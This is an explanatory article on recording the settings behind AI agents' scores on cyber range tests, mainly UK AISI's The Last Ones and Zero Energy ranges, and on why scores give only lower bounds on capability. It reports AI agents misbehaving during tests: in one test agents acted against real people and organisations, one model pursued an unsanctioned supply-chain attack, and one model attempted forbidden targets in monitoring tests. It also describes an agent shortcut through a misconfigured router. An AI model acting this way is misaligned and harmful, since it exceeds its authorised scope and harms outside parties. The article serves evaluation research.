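# Capability profiles in cyber range tests of AI agents: recording the model, tools, memory and compute behind a score

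## What a cyber range test measures and what a capability profile is

A cyber range is an isolated imitation of a computer network, built for practising or testing attacks and defences. Most of the demand for ranges probably comes from training people, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025). More recently, evaluators have begun using ranges to test AI models. They connect a language model to a machine in the imitation network, give it a goal such as stealing the contents of a database, and measure how far it gets. Ghanem worked on these ranges at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models and has published a series of such results.

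The score from a cyber range test depends on the model, the machine it worked from, the programs installed there, how much text it could process before the evaluator stopped it, and whether anyone helped it. A capability profile is the record of those settings.

Governments pay for these tests to learn what a model can do before criminals use it. Ghanem explains that AISI often gets access to a model before its release and has a short time to assess it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* states that the purpose is to inform how governments prepare, while partners such as the National Cyber Security Centre turn the findings into advice for businesses. The tests also give defenders some warning. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent ones performed about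 as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. If that gap holds, a closed model's result today roughly predicts what people will be able to run privately, with the safeguards removed, in four to seven months.

Ghanem acknowledges that a range is a substitute and would also like direct information on where real attackers get stuck, if there were a cheap way to get it.

### Agents, sandboxes and flags

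A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, an evaluator wraps it in a program called a scaffold (or harness), which runs a loop. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of the tools it may use. The model replies with a command. The scaffold runs the command on a computer and sends the output back to the model, which replies with another command. The loop continues until the agent reaches the goal, gives up or runs out of budget.

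*Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, a survey of such tests, describes a simple version of the loop in Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security exercises from the time of GPT-4o. The agent ran a command, observed the output and updated its memory, which held the initial instructions and the last three exchanges. The loop stopped after 15 rounds.

The agent's commands actually run, so the evaluator runs them in a sandbox to prevent harm. The sandbox is a set of containers or virtual machines (computers imitated in software) that keeps the agent away from the evaluator's own systems. It does not necessarily cut the agent off from the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which the institute isolated its agents in virtual machines but deliberately gave them internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it too. In a few runs, an agent took action against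 real people and organisations without breaking out of the sandbox. AISI has since decided that internet access needs a positive justification each time it is allowed in a cyber test.

The simplest thing to put in a sandbox is a capture-the-flag (CTF) task. The task's author hides a string, the flag, on a vulnerable server, and the agent solves the task by finding and submitting it. Grading is trivial because a program only has to compare two strings. Public CTF tasks also come with a human baseline, since hundreds of people may have tried them in competitions. But competitors also publish their solutions, which is one reason AISI commissions its own tasks.

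Ghanem has other criticisms of the format besides leaked answers. Scores depend only on whether the agent finds the flag, so an agent that nearly succeeded scores the same as one that never got started. Most tasks involve only Linux servers, set up as a handful of containers that can all connect to each other, with few false trails and hardly any defensive monitoring. Competitions also leave out the patient surveying that makes up much of real network intrusion, because it would bore competitors, but Ghanem expects this work to reveal the most about how models differ from people.

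Some evidence suggests that the missing part matters. *CyScenarioBench*, from the AI security testing company Irregular, reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in sequence or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that task-only tests underestimate operational risk. The finding seems to support the opposite conclusion, because a model that can do each task but can't combine them is less dangerous than its CTF score suggests. Either way, a CTF score alone is a poor measure of how well a model can carry out a whole attack.

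### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A range links weaknesses into a chain that the agent has to work through. According to Ghanem, AISI builds its ranges from virtual machines on its own physical servers, which lets it include Windows computers, put firewalls between parts of the network, and leave a document in one place that reveals something about another.

The best known of these ranges is "The Last Ones", which imitates a small company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The agent starts with a connection to the network but, as The Decoder notes, no login credentials. It must extract sensitive data from a protected internal database, according to McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. This requires it to survey the network, exploit weak points, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and take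 apart unfamiliar software to see how it works. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, grouped under nine milestones. Agents earn partial credit for the milestones they reach, the ninth of which is full takeover of the network.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete the range. The earlier paper on the range, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, put the time at 14 hours. Because the estimates differ, they are little more than a rough indication of scale.

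AISI's other range from the same period, "Cooling Tower", imitates an attack on an industrial control system, the sort of computer that runs physical machinery. It has only seven steps, but it went unsolved for longer. When AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, the model failed to complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. As AISI pointed out, the result therefore showed very little about whether the model could attack industrial equipment.

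In any chain of steps, an agent that stalls at step 11 gets no chance to show what it could have done at step 12. The reason for the stall can also be unclear. When the open-weight model GLM-5.2 stopped making progress on The Last Ones, AISI could not tell from the trajectory whether the model lacked the security skill for that step or the ability to keep a long plan going. A range measures how far an agent gets along one path from one starting point. This is closer to a real attack than capturing a flag is, but it makes failures harder to diagnose.

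### One run, from start to score

Before the agent types its first command, an evaluator running a model on The Last Ones has made several decisions that will affect the score.

The evaluator chooses which *model* to run, including the version, since one product name can cover several. AISI received two successive versions of Mythos Preview, and the later one completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier one. The evaluator also sets how much the model may reason before each reply, and decides with the provider whether to keep on the safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and access rules that block harmful requests from ordinary customers. AISI has commonly had the filters switched off because it wants to know what the model can do rather than what the public can get it to do.

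The agent then needs a *host* to work from, and the host needs a position relative to the *range*. On The Last Ones, the agent is already on the network. On AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, this setting went wrong. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the intended start as a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools, with no credentials for the target's Windows network. A misconfigured router let the agents reach protected internal services from that machine without first breaking into the outer ones. The score therefore reflects the position the agents actually had rather than the one AISI designed.

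The next part of the profile is the *tools and scaffold*. For The Last Ones, AISI used a standard ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting, and gave it Kali's tools and some further security software. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) paired models with their makers' own coding harnesses where these existed, so GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex. It also supplied extra tools, chosen from its team's own experience of penetration testing, with short instructions for using them. This part of the profile also includes the wording of the task. An evaluator can name only the objective, as AISI did on Zero Energy, or break the job into guided subtasks, as Cybench did in one of its two modes.

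*Memory* becomes a problem during a run because a model can take in only a limited number of tokens, units of text about the size of a short word, in one call. This limit is the context window. The smallest window in McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment was 200,000 tokens, whereas a run on The Last Ones can process up to 100 million. AISI's agents make room by replacing earlier parts of the run with a summary, a method called context compaction. Cybench's agent kept only the last three exchanges.

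The *budget* determines when a run must end. AISI's budget of 100 million tokens covers everything the model reads and writes. *AgentCyberRange* allowed 500 steps for attacks that move through an internal network, with a two-hour timeout. These limits can't be converted into each other, because one step may use a few hundred tokens or many thousands.

A single run might also be lucky, so the number of *attempts* affects what anyone can conclude from the result. AISI usually repeats a test on The Last Ones ten times for its newest models. The *feedback* a model receives also affects what anyone can conclude. In the runs that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the evaluators told the model whether it had completed the task but gave it no indication of partial progress.

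The remaining decision concerns *collaboration*. The agent works alone on The Last Ones, but Ghanem describes sessions on CTF tasks in which a person gave hints between commands. An evaluator could also run several agents on the same network.

When a run stops, AISI counts the steps completed. It publishes the number of attempts that reached the end and the average number of steps completed, which was 22 of 32 for the first version of Mythos Preview. The average is more informative when most runs fail, but it counts all steps equally, although the later ones take longer. In the earlier paper, the best single run also completed 22 steps, or 69% of them, but by the paper's estimate those steps represented about 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need, or 43%.

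### The capability profile

A capability profile is a record of the settings under which an evaluator tested an agent. It includes any setting that could change the score if it were changed while the names of the model and range stayed the same. The score is not part of the profile. The decisions in the run above give the profile seven entries.

| Entry | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, reasoning settings, safeguards on or off |
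| Host and range | The machine the agent works from, with its software, resources, network access and credentials; the defences in the range |
| Tools and scaffold | The programs the agent can call, the loop around the model, the wording of the task |
| Memory | Context window, compaction, stored notes |
| Budget | Caps on tokens, steps, time or money |
| Attempts and feedback | Number of runs and submissions, what the agent learns about its progress, how the score is worked out |
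| Collaboration | Help from people, other agents |

The term "capability profile", in this sense, is a working label and does not come from a standard. McFadyen and colleagues call much the same thing the evaluation's "protocol", and AISI calls it the "testing setup" or "configuration". McFadyen and colleagues argue that budgets, feedback and submission rules are part of what defines a measurement, not incidental implementation details. Published sources often omit such information. They reviewed 61 sources for five benchmarks in fields such as coding, mathematics and medicine, but not cyber tests, and found that 42 gave no token budget, 57 gave no cap on the number of turns, and 34 did not say how many times the evaluator had run each task.

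Part of a profile may already exist as a configuration file. AISI's *Inspect Cyber* presents a software package that uses one such file to specify the evaluation and another to specify the infrastructure it needs, so that a researcher can produce variants with different prompts or permissions. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint exercise by several governments' AI institutes, used variants of this kind. The testers ran two models on CTF-style benchmarks, changing the prompts and removing some of the agents' tools to see which variables mattered. But a configuration file records only what the evaluator meant to build, so the actual build also needs checking, as the router in Zero Energy showed.

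Some authors use "capability profile" in a different sense, to mean an agent's pattern of strengths and weaknesses. *LiveMACE* (2026), a benchmark for agents in changing markets, combines measurements of tool use into a score for the agent's "overall capability profile". A profile in this sense describes results, such as "good at web exploitation, poor at cryptography". A profile as defined above would include details such as "100 million tokens, ten runs, no credentials".

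"Host" is even more ambiguous. Network engineers use it for any computer on a network, so the "approximately 20 hosts" that AISI counts in The Last Ones are the machines in the simulated company. Some technical documents use it for the scaffold, the program that runs the model. In a capability profile, "host" means only the machine from which the agent works.

### A lower bound on capability is not an estimate of risk

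Write S(m, p) for the average score that model m would get on a given range under settings p, and C(m) for the highest average it could reach under any settings. Then for whatever settings the evaluator happened to choose,

S(m, p) ≤ C(m).

The measured score is a lower bound on what the model can do on that range. A success shows that the model can complete the task under those settings, but a failure is much weaker evidence, because a bigger budget or a better scaffold might have led to success. Elicitation is the evaluator's search for settings that bring the score closer to what the model can do, and nobody can be sure when that search is finished. McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound because they tried one plain scaffold and a few simple techniques. AISI similarly stressed that the Zero Energy results show minimum capabilities, not upper limits,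 according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Evaluators sometimes accept a loose bound on purpose. For its trend lines on narrow tasks, AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI acknowledges that this limit understates the newest models' capabilities, but it keeps results comparable across years.

The inequality needs two qualifications. First, with ten runs, S is an estimate, and the measured average can exceed the true one by chance. One complete solve is still enough to show that the agent can sometimes complete the range. Second, the bound applies to the range as built. If a fault in the network gives the agent a shortcut, the score is a lower bound on performance with the shortcut, and the same model might do worse on the network the designers intended.

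A risk estimate, by contrast, covers how likely somebody is to do real damage with the model, and how much. An attacker needs access to the model, a way past its safeguards, an initial foothold in the victim's network, and enough speed or stealth to finish before a security team reacts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes a passage in which AISI lists much the same barriers. The Last Ones removes several of them by design. It gives the agent the foothold, has no active defenders, and imposes no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. From the first complete solve, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own, once someone had given it access to the network. AISI declined to say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. RAND's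 *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that such tests should include environments with active defenders, which would bring their results closer to an estimate of risk.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports sceptics' observation that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its launch. This is decent evidence against reading a benchmark score as a forecast of damage, but the score can still be a lower bound on what the model can do. A model may well be able to take over a small network even if its provider's filters, or a shortage of people trying, prevent this.

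A range score can therefore understate a model's ability, because the budget was small or the scaffold crude, and also overstate how well the model would do against a real network, because nobody was defending the simulated one. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. A test in which the agent works alone also doesn't measure how much the model could help a human attacker. According to Help Net Security, AISI did not measure this for the models that solved Zero Energy, but it expects that a person steering the agent could improve on the results.

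## The model: version, reasoning settings and safeguards

The first entry in a capability profile is the model. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Several checkpoints with different abilities can share a product name, so the name alone doesn't identify which one was tested. For another team to repeat a test, the evaluator has to record the checkpoint and its date, whether it was a pre-release or public version, and whether its weights are open. The entry also covers settings that can change between tests of the same checkpoint: how much the model may reason before it replies, how much randomness goes into its choice of words, and which safeguards are active.

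### Names, dates and weights

Similar names can belong to different models. McFadyen and colleagues list GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Codex separately, both with a release date of December 2025. Their CTF results cover only GPT-5.2 Codex, while their results in mathematics, medicine and software engineering cover only GPT-5.2. Combining the two sets of scores under "GPT-5.2" would attribute two models' results to one.

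It is unclear which version of GPT-5.5 AISI ran on The Last Ones. AISI's text gives a result for "GPT-5.5", but The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a curve on AISI's chart as "GPT-5.5-Cyber". A separate variant probably exists, because Epoch AI mentions adding a score for "GPT 5.5-cyber" on another benchmark.

The date matters partly because of what the model may have read in training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. OpenAI was worried that the training data might have included the test material or discussion of it (contamination), so it built a second set from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6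 Sol, which suggests that memorization wasn't the main explanation. Readers can only make this kind of check if the profile records when the training data ends.

An open-weight model is easier to identify exactly than a closed one. Anyone can keep the exact file, and AISI notes that the provider can't change or withdraw it later. A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the evaluator has to rely on the developer to say which checkpoint produced the replies. Even with an open model, the profile should name the company whose servers ran it, because services can differ in how far they compress a model to save money. AISI did not use the makers' own services for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

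### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest evidence that checkpoints matter comes from two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The early checkpoint, which AISI reported on in April 2026, completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability doesn't always require a new model release.

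The shared name caused confusion. GPT-5.5 had also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which fits the sceptics' view that it matched Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that some benchmark comparisons had used the early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5. It estimated that the later version was about 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber capability (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. Epoch AI also attributed the confusion partly to the benchmarks, since both models were already near the maximum score on many of them.

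Even the labels meant to fix the problem can mislead. Epoch AI calls the stronger version "April" because Anthropic gave it to outside partners on 7 April, but AISI's April report covers the weaker version. Anyone who matched the label to the report by month would therefore get the wrong version. McFadyen and colleagues avoid this by stating that they used the newer of AISI's two checkpoints and identifying which AISI report it matches.

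Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to show how much better the newer one was. If the two checkpoints were equally good and the nine successes on The Last Ones fell at random among the 20 runs, the newer checkpoint would still get six or more of them about 18% of the time. The early checkpoint's failure on Cooling Tower is also weak evidence that it can't complete that range, because a model that succeeds one time in five will fail ten attempts in a row about 11% of the time.

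The 18% figure understates the evidence for a real improvement, because results improved on both ranges. The later version also scores well above the early one on Epoch AI's index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks, including AISI's ranges. Even with a small sample, one valid completion is enough to show that the newer checkpoint can complete Cooling Tower.

The whole difference also can't be confidently attributed to the checkpoint, because neither of AISI's reports gives the reasoning settings for the range runs or states whether safeguards were active. AISI probably kept these the same, since it presents the results as a comparison of checkpoints, but readers have to assume this.

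### Reasoning effort and sampling temperature

Many current models write out reasoning before they reply. The customer can usually choose how much, with a label such as "high" or a cap on reasoning tokens. For a cyber agent, this setting affects how much the model reasons about the output of one command before it issues the next.

In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues ran every model at high reasoning effort ("xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's). They allowed up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, reportedly peaks at that limit. Keeping these settings fixed made it easier to compare successive models and to study the effect of the total budget.

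The experiment also can't show whether a different effort setting would have changed the ranking of the models. Providers define their own effort labels, so Anthropic's "xhigh" and OpenAI's "high" may not produce the same amount of reasoning. There is also little reason to expect the best reasoning allowance for an exam question to be the best for an agent in a network, which can often learn more by running another command than by reasoning for longer. More reasoning may not help at all, as McFadyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer trajectories made performance worse.

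The 16,000-token cap on reasoning applies to each call, but the reasoning also counts towards the token budget for the whole run, along with everything the model reads. Late in a run, when the model has to reread 100,000 tokens of history, a call with 16,000 tokens of reasoning uses 116,000 tokens, and a call with 4,000 uses 104,000. Cutting the reasoning by three quarters therefore makes room for only about 12% more calls. Early in the run, with 2,000 tokens of history, the same cut would make room for three times as many calls. The best reasoning allowance could therefore change during a run, which a test with one fixed allowance can't detect.

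These settings may not apply to The Last Ones. McFadyen and colleagues state them for their main suite, which contained no cyber tests, and took their cyber results from earlier AISI runs. They describe the token caps, context compaction and tools for those runs, but not the reasoning settings. The study is good evidence about the effect of a larger budget, but readers can't learn from it which reasoning settings Mythos Preview used when it took over the network.

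Sampling temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. At each point, the model assigns a score z to every possible next token. It then chooses token i with probability

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where T is the temperature. If two tokens differ in score by 2, the model prefers the better one by about 7 to 1 at a temperature of 1, and by about 55 to 1 at 0.5. As T approaches zero, the model almost always takes the top choice.

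A low temperature is useful for grading because it makes the results more consistent. McFadyen and colleagues set the temperature to zero for the model that graded some of their answers. But when an agent is tested on a range, ten runs at a low temperature may all follow much the same path and get stuck in the same place, so they provide less information than ten varied attempts. Some providers don't let customers change the temperature of their reasoning models. In that case, the profile should state that the evaluator used the provider's default.

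### Safeguards on and safeguards off

A model has several layers of safeguards, some easier to remove than others. A provider can switch off the classifiers that check for misuse while the model is running if an evaluator needs them off. Refusal training is part of the model's weights, so it stays unless the provider supplies a differently trained version. OpenAI also describes a later layer, in which it detects misuse after the fact and can then disrupt abusers.

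"Safeguards off" can therefore mean several things. AISI's incident report describes tests with "some safety filters disabled", so others may have stayed on. A good profile lists each layer of safeguards and its status.

AISI's usual choice, a test without cyber classifiers, measures what the model can do, which matters to governments because somebody may steal the model or get past its safeguards. A test of the public product measures what an ordinary customer can obtain. That is the more relevant question for a company wondering what this month's criminals can do with a standard account. The setting also changes what a success or failure means:

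| | Agent completes the range | Agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | The model can do it. Whether the public can obtain this is unknown. | Some evidence that the model can't do it under these settings. |
| Safeguards on | The model can do it, and a customer with the same access and settings could obtain this. | The model may lack the ability, or the safeguards may have stopped it. |

If a report omits the setting, the reader doesn't know which row applies. A success still shows capability, but not whether the public can access it, and a failure shows very little. Engadget reports that the models tested on Zero Energy lacked the cyber guardrails of the public versions, so that result belongs in the first row.

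"Safeguards on" can also mean different settings for different accounts. OpenAI warns that its published Astra results reflect access through Daybreak Blue, a route by which defenders can get more of the model's cyber capability, and "not the default production configuration". Conversely, OpenAI makes the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. The same question to the same model could therefore get different answers depending on who asked it.

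The product used to access the model can also affect the result. OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorised actions and warns that this may interrupt legitimate work, including long agent runs. ChatGPT and Codex may prompt the user to review the action before continuing, but a task run through the API, the interface that programs use, stops. An automated range test through the API could therefore fail where a person using Codex would have approved the action and continued.

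Testing only with safeguards on could even rank models in the wrong order. Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused more of OpenAI's set of attempts to get around its cyber rules (91.5% versus 59%). A range test of the public products might give Sol, the older model, a higher score because it refused fewer tasks. These refusal rates come from prompts designed to elicit forbidden help, so they don't predict how often either model would refuse a range task.

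Evaluators can also leave classifiers running without letting them block anything. OpenAI calls this "observation-only mode" and used it in a test of whether models would attack the surrounding security infrastructure rather than do their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark environment, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns that the figures do not describe normal production use. In principle, this mode lets an evaluator measure the model's unrestricted behaviour and count how often a classifier would have intervened in the same runs. It can't show what the agent would have done after being blocked.

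Evaluators usually report separately how well safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6 and described its performance on safeguards and security as mixed. For an open-weight model, a score measured with safeguards on soon goes out of date, because users who hold the weights can often reverse refusal training, as AISI points out, and nobody can force them to run a classifier.

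### Refusals that look like failures

A CTF grader checks only the flag, so an agent that declines to try gets the same zero as one that tried and failed. Unless someone looks further, the refusal is recorded as a lack of skill.

In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused narrow cyber tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. AISI reports that safeguards largely did not impede its tests of open-weight models, so its overall comparison is probably sound. If the refusals had been more common and gone unnoticed, though, a reader would have concluded that the model was bad at reverse engineering.

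On a range, one refusal can also keep a model from completing later steps. For example, a model that refused to do the reverse engineering in The Last Ones would stall there just as if it lacked the skill.

Leaving refused runs out of the score only partly solves the problem. Suppose an agent completes a range in three of ten runs, fails in three, and refuses in four. Its success rate is 30% over all runs and 50% over the runs it attempted. The second rate is a better measure of ability only if the refusals are unrelated to difficulty. If a model tends to refuse one kind of task, as DeepSeek V4-Pro did, dropping those tasks also changes the mix of skills tested. The evaluator should publish all three counts so readers can see both rates.

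To get those counts, evaluators read the transcript, the full record of the model's messages, its commands and their output. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* page lists an October 2025 case study on using transcript analysis for agent tests. In clear cases, a model that refuses typically states that it won't continue and issues no more commands. When a classifier intervenes, the transcript may contain a notice from the provider in place of the model's reply. An agent that is trying and failing keeps issuing commands that produce errors or make no progress, until it gives up or exhausts its budget.

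Evaluators can test whether classifiers caused an agent's failure by running the same checkpoint on the same task with the classifiers off and every other setting unchanged. The classifiers explain much of the earlier failure if the agent now succeeds far more often, but probably don't if it fails at the same point.

A refusal is hard to identify when the model makes a weak attempt without saying so, because the transcript may look just like that of a model without the skill. Turning off the classifiers won't help if the refusal comes from training. An evaluator who can't tell whether the model refused or lacked the skill should mark the run as unresolved.

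## The host and the range: starting position, network access and defenders

The same checkpoint, with the same safeguards, can take over one network and get nowhere in another. Its score on a single network can also change with the machine it works from. The second entry in a capability profile therefore describes the host and the range together, and it should cover at least these settings:

| Setting | How it can change the score |
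|---|---|
| Host's operating system and software | An agent without a suitable tool has to download one or write one |
| Processor and memory limits | Commands may run slowly or crash |
| Internet access | The agent can read documentation, fetch software and perhaps find a published solution |
| Credentials at the start | A working login can save hours of effort |
| Position outside or inside the network | An agent outside has to break in first |
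| Patch level | Older software has more publicly known flaws |
| Planted or unplanted weaknesses | A planted weakness guarantees that a route exists |
| Automated defences | Security software may block the agent's tools |
| Human or AI defenders | A defender may notice the agent and remove it |

Nearly all of these settings matter for interpreting Zero Energy, the AISI range whose results came out on 1 December 2026.

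### Zero Energy

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April, AISI built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Zero Energy is the hardest so far. It took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security company SpecterOps (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI expected that no public model would complete it in 2026 (Diario TI, *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*).

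The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, the network has three Active Directory forests, one each for the corporate, management and research parts. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and a forest is a self-contained installation of it. The defences include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for sensitive administrative work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (security software that runs on individual machines).

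Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route that its designers planted for an agent to find. This makes a success more informative, since the agent has to find a way through that the designers didn't intend. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI, citing a newsletter. But if every model had failed, nobody could have said whether the models were too weak or the network had no way through. Designers who don't know the route also can't divide it into steps in advance and award partial credit, the way AISI does on The Last Ones.

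From their Kali Linux host, the agents had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain and prove it by recovering the password hash of its built-in Administrator account. (A hash is the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password.)

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs that it completed, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. An infrastructure problem cut short its twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

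AISI cautioned that Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different setup, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026). Still, the Astra models' successes make Sol's failure more informative, because they show that the range can be solved.

The Zero Energy result probably exaggerates the difference between the models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two generations on several sets of tasks. The average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra on CyScenarioBench, from 17% to 39% on the "Hard" challenges of another suite, FrontierCyber, and from zero to 100% on Zero Energy. A range with one goal has one level of difficulty, so when only one of two models can reach the goal, the gap between them looks larger than it would on a broader set of tasks.

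According to Help Net Security, the agents formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography. This behaviour surprised AISI, which had not seen it in its earlier ranges.

### The router fault

The misconfigured router let the agents skip the outward-facing machines that AISI meant them to take over first. An agent could make its connections appear to come from inside the range and so reach even the domain controllers, the servers that run Active Directory. Diario TI reports that AISI's own review missed the fault.

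Mathur quotes AISI's description of the result as "a position of assumed compromise". Security testers use similar terms for exercises that begin inside a network, on the assumption that somebody will eventually get in. These exercises often give the tester an ordinary employee's login. The Zero Energy agents had no login, so they started with less access than many such exercises provide, but more than AISI had intended.

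A little arithmetic shows how this changes the meaning of the score. Let e be the probability that an agent gets past the outer machines, and t the probability that it takes over the research domain once it can reach the internal services. On the network AISI designed, the success rate would be roughly

e × t.

On the network AISI actually built, the agent could skip the first stage, so the test measured only t, the chance of completing the rest of the range. GPT-6.2 Astra won all 12 runs, which would happen less than 5% of the time if t were below 78%, so its t must be high. But the runs provide almost no information about e, the chance of completing the first stage. If e were 50%, the model would solve the intended range, where the first stage is required, only about half the time.

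The value of e may not be small, because a model that can defeat hardened internal services can probably defeat some outward-facing ones, and an agent that takes a shortcut may not have needed it. This remains a guess until AISI tests the corrected range. Mathur reports that the next version will have stronger network isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Results from the outside position would give an estimate of e × t, and results from the inside position would give an estimate of t. Dividing the first by the second would then give an estimate of e.

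The fault could count as a legitimate weakness only if the router stands for equipment that the fictional company would own. Real companies misconfigure their routers too, and nobody planted this error for the agents to find. But if the router was part of the machinery that connects the test host to the range, the agents exploited a weakness in the test that no real company would have. AISI's plan to correct the fault suggests that it doesn't regard the shortcut as part of the exercise.

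The fault matters less for comparing the models. All three presumably had the same shortcut, so Sol failed even with an easier start than AISI had planned. The fault also cannot fully explain the Astra models' success, since they still had to get through the internal defences without a login.

If the NCSC reviewed only the design, it could not have caught this mistake. An evaluator can catch such errors before the first run by checking from the host that everything meant to be out of reach is. The profile should then record the starting position the evaluator found.

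### How Zero Energy differed from a real company's network

AISI turned off a group of Windows defences called virtualization-based security, which includes Credential Guard. Credential Guard keeps login secrets separate from the rest of Windows by using its own virtualization layer. AISI found that this layer didn't work well on the range's Windows computers, which were already virtual machines. A carefully hardened company might well have had this protection. Its absence may have helped the agents, because attackers commonly move through Windows networks by stealing login secrets from one machine and using them on another, but it is hard to say how much.

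The machines also lacked at least ten weeks of security updates, because their patches dated from before September 2026 and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. This matters more if the model's training data covers those weeks, because the agent might then know about flaws that the network's owner had not yet fixed. A profile therefore needs the patch date, the test date and the training data cutoff. AISI's account of the agents' work emphasises original research, which suggests that known flaws were not the main explanation for their results.

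Some other differences probably made the range harder than a real network. It had no real users, whom attackers often trick, and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that large organisations accumulate. The network was also small and entirely on the company's own premises. AISI pointed out that a fully on-premises network is unusual today, since most organisations rely on cloud services to manage logins and security. Zero Energy therefore provides little evidence about attacks on cloud systems, and it isn't obvious whether a cloud version would be easier or harder.

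The goal was also narrow. AISI asked the agent to recover an administrator's password hash, which is the difficult part of many attacks, but did not ask it to find valuable research, move that research out of the network or disrupt the company's work.

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The findings are a floor only for the range as built, which the missing Windows defences and the router fault made easier.

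Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. That judgement is based partly on what the NCSC knows about those networks. Many of them presumably have weaker defences than Zero Energy, so a model wouldn't need to perform as well as it did there to get into some of them.

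### Internet access

AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, meaning that the agent could not use its host to reach anything outside the range. The test as a whole was not necessarily offline, because a closed model runs on its developer's servers and the scaffold has to contact it there.

AISI had allowed internet access in some earlier tests, including a July 2026 test in which agents acted against real people and organisations. It later published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, an attempt to reach victims through software or services they depend on.

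AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests in response to the incident (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, AISI, 2026). With support from the NCSC, it tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of runs, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. By 1 October it had finished the first phase of this work and could resume most of its testing.

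Removing internet access was necessary for safety, but the resulting scores may understate what a model could do for an attacker, who would normally be online. An agent with internet access can look up the manual for an unfamiliar program, download a tool that its host lacks, or read about a recently discovered flaw. Without it, the agent has to rely on its training and whatever is on the host.

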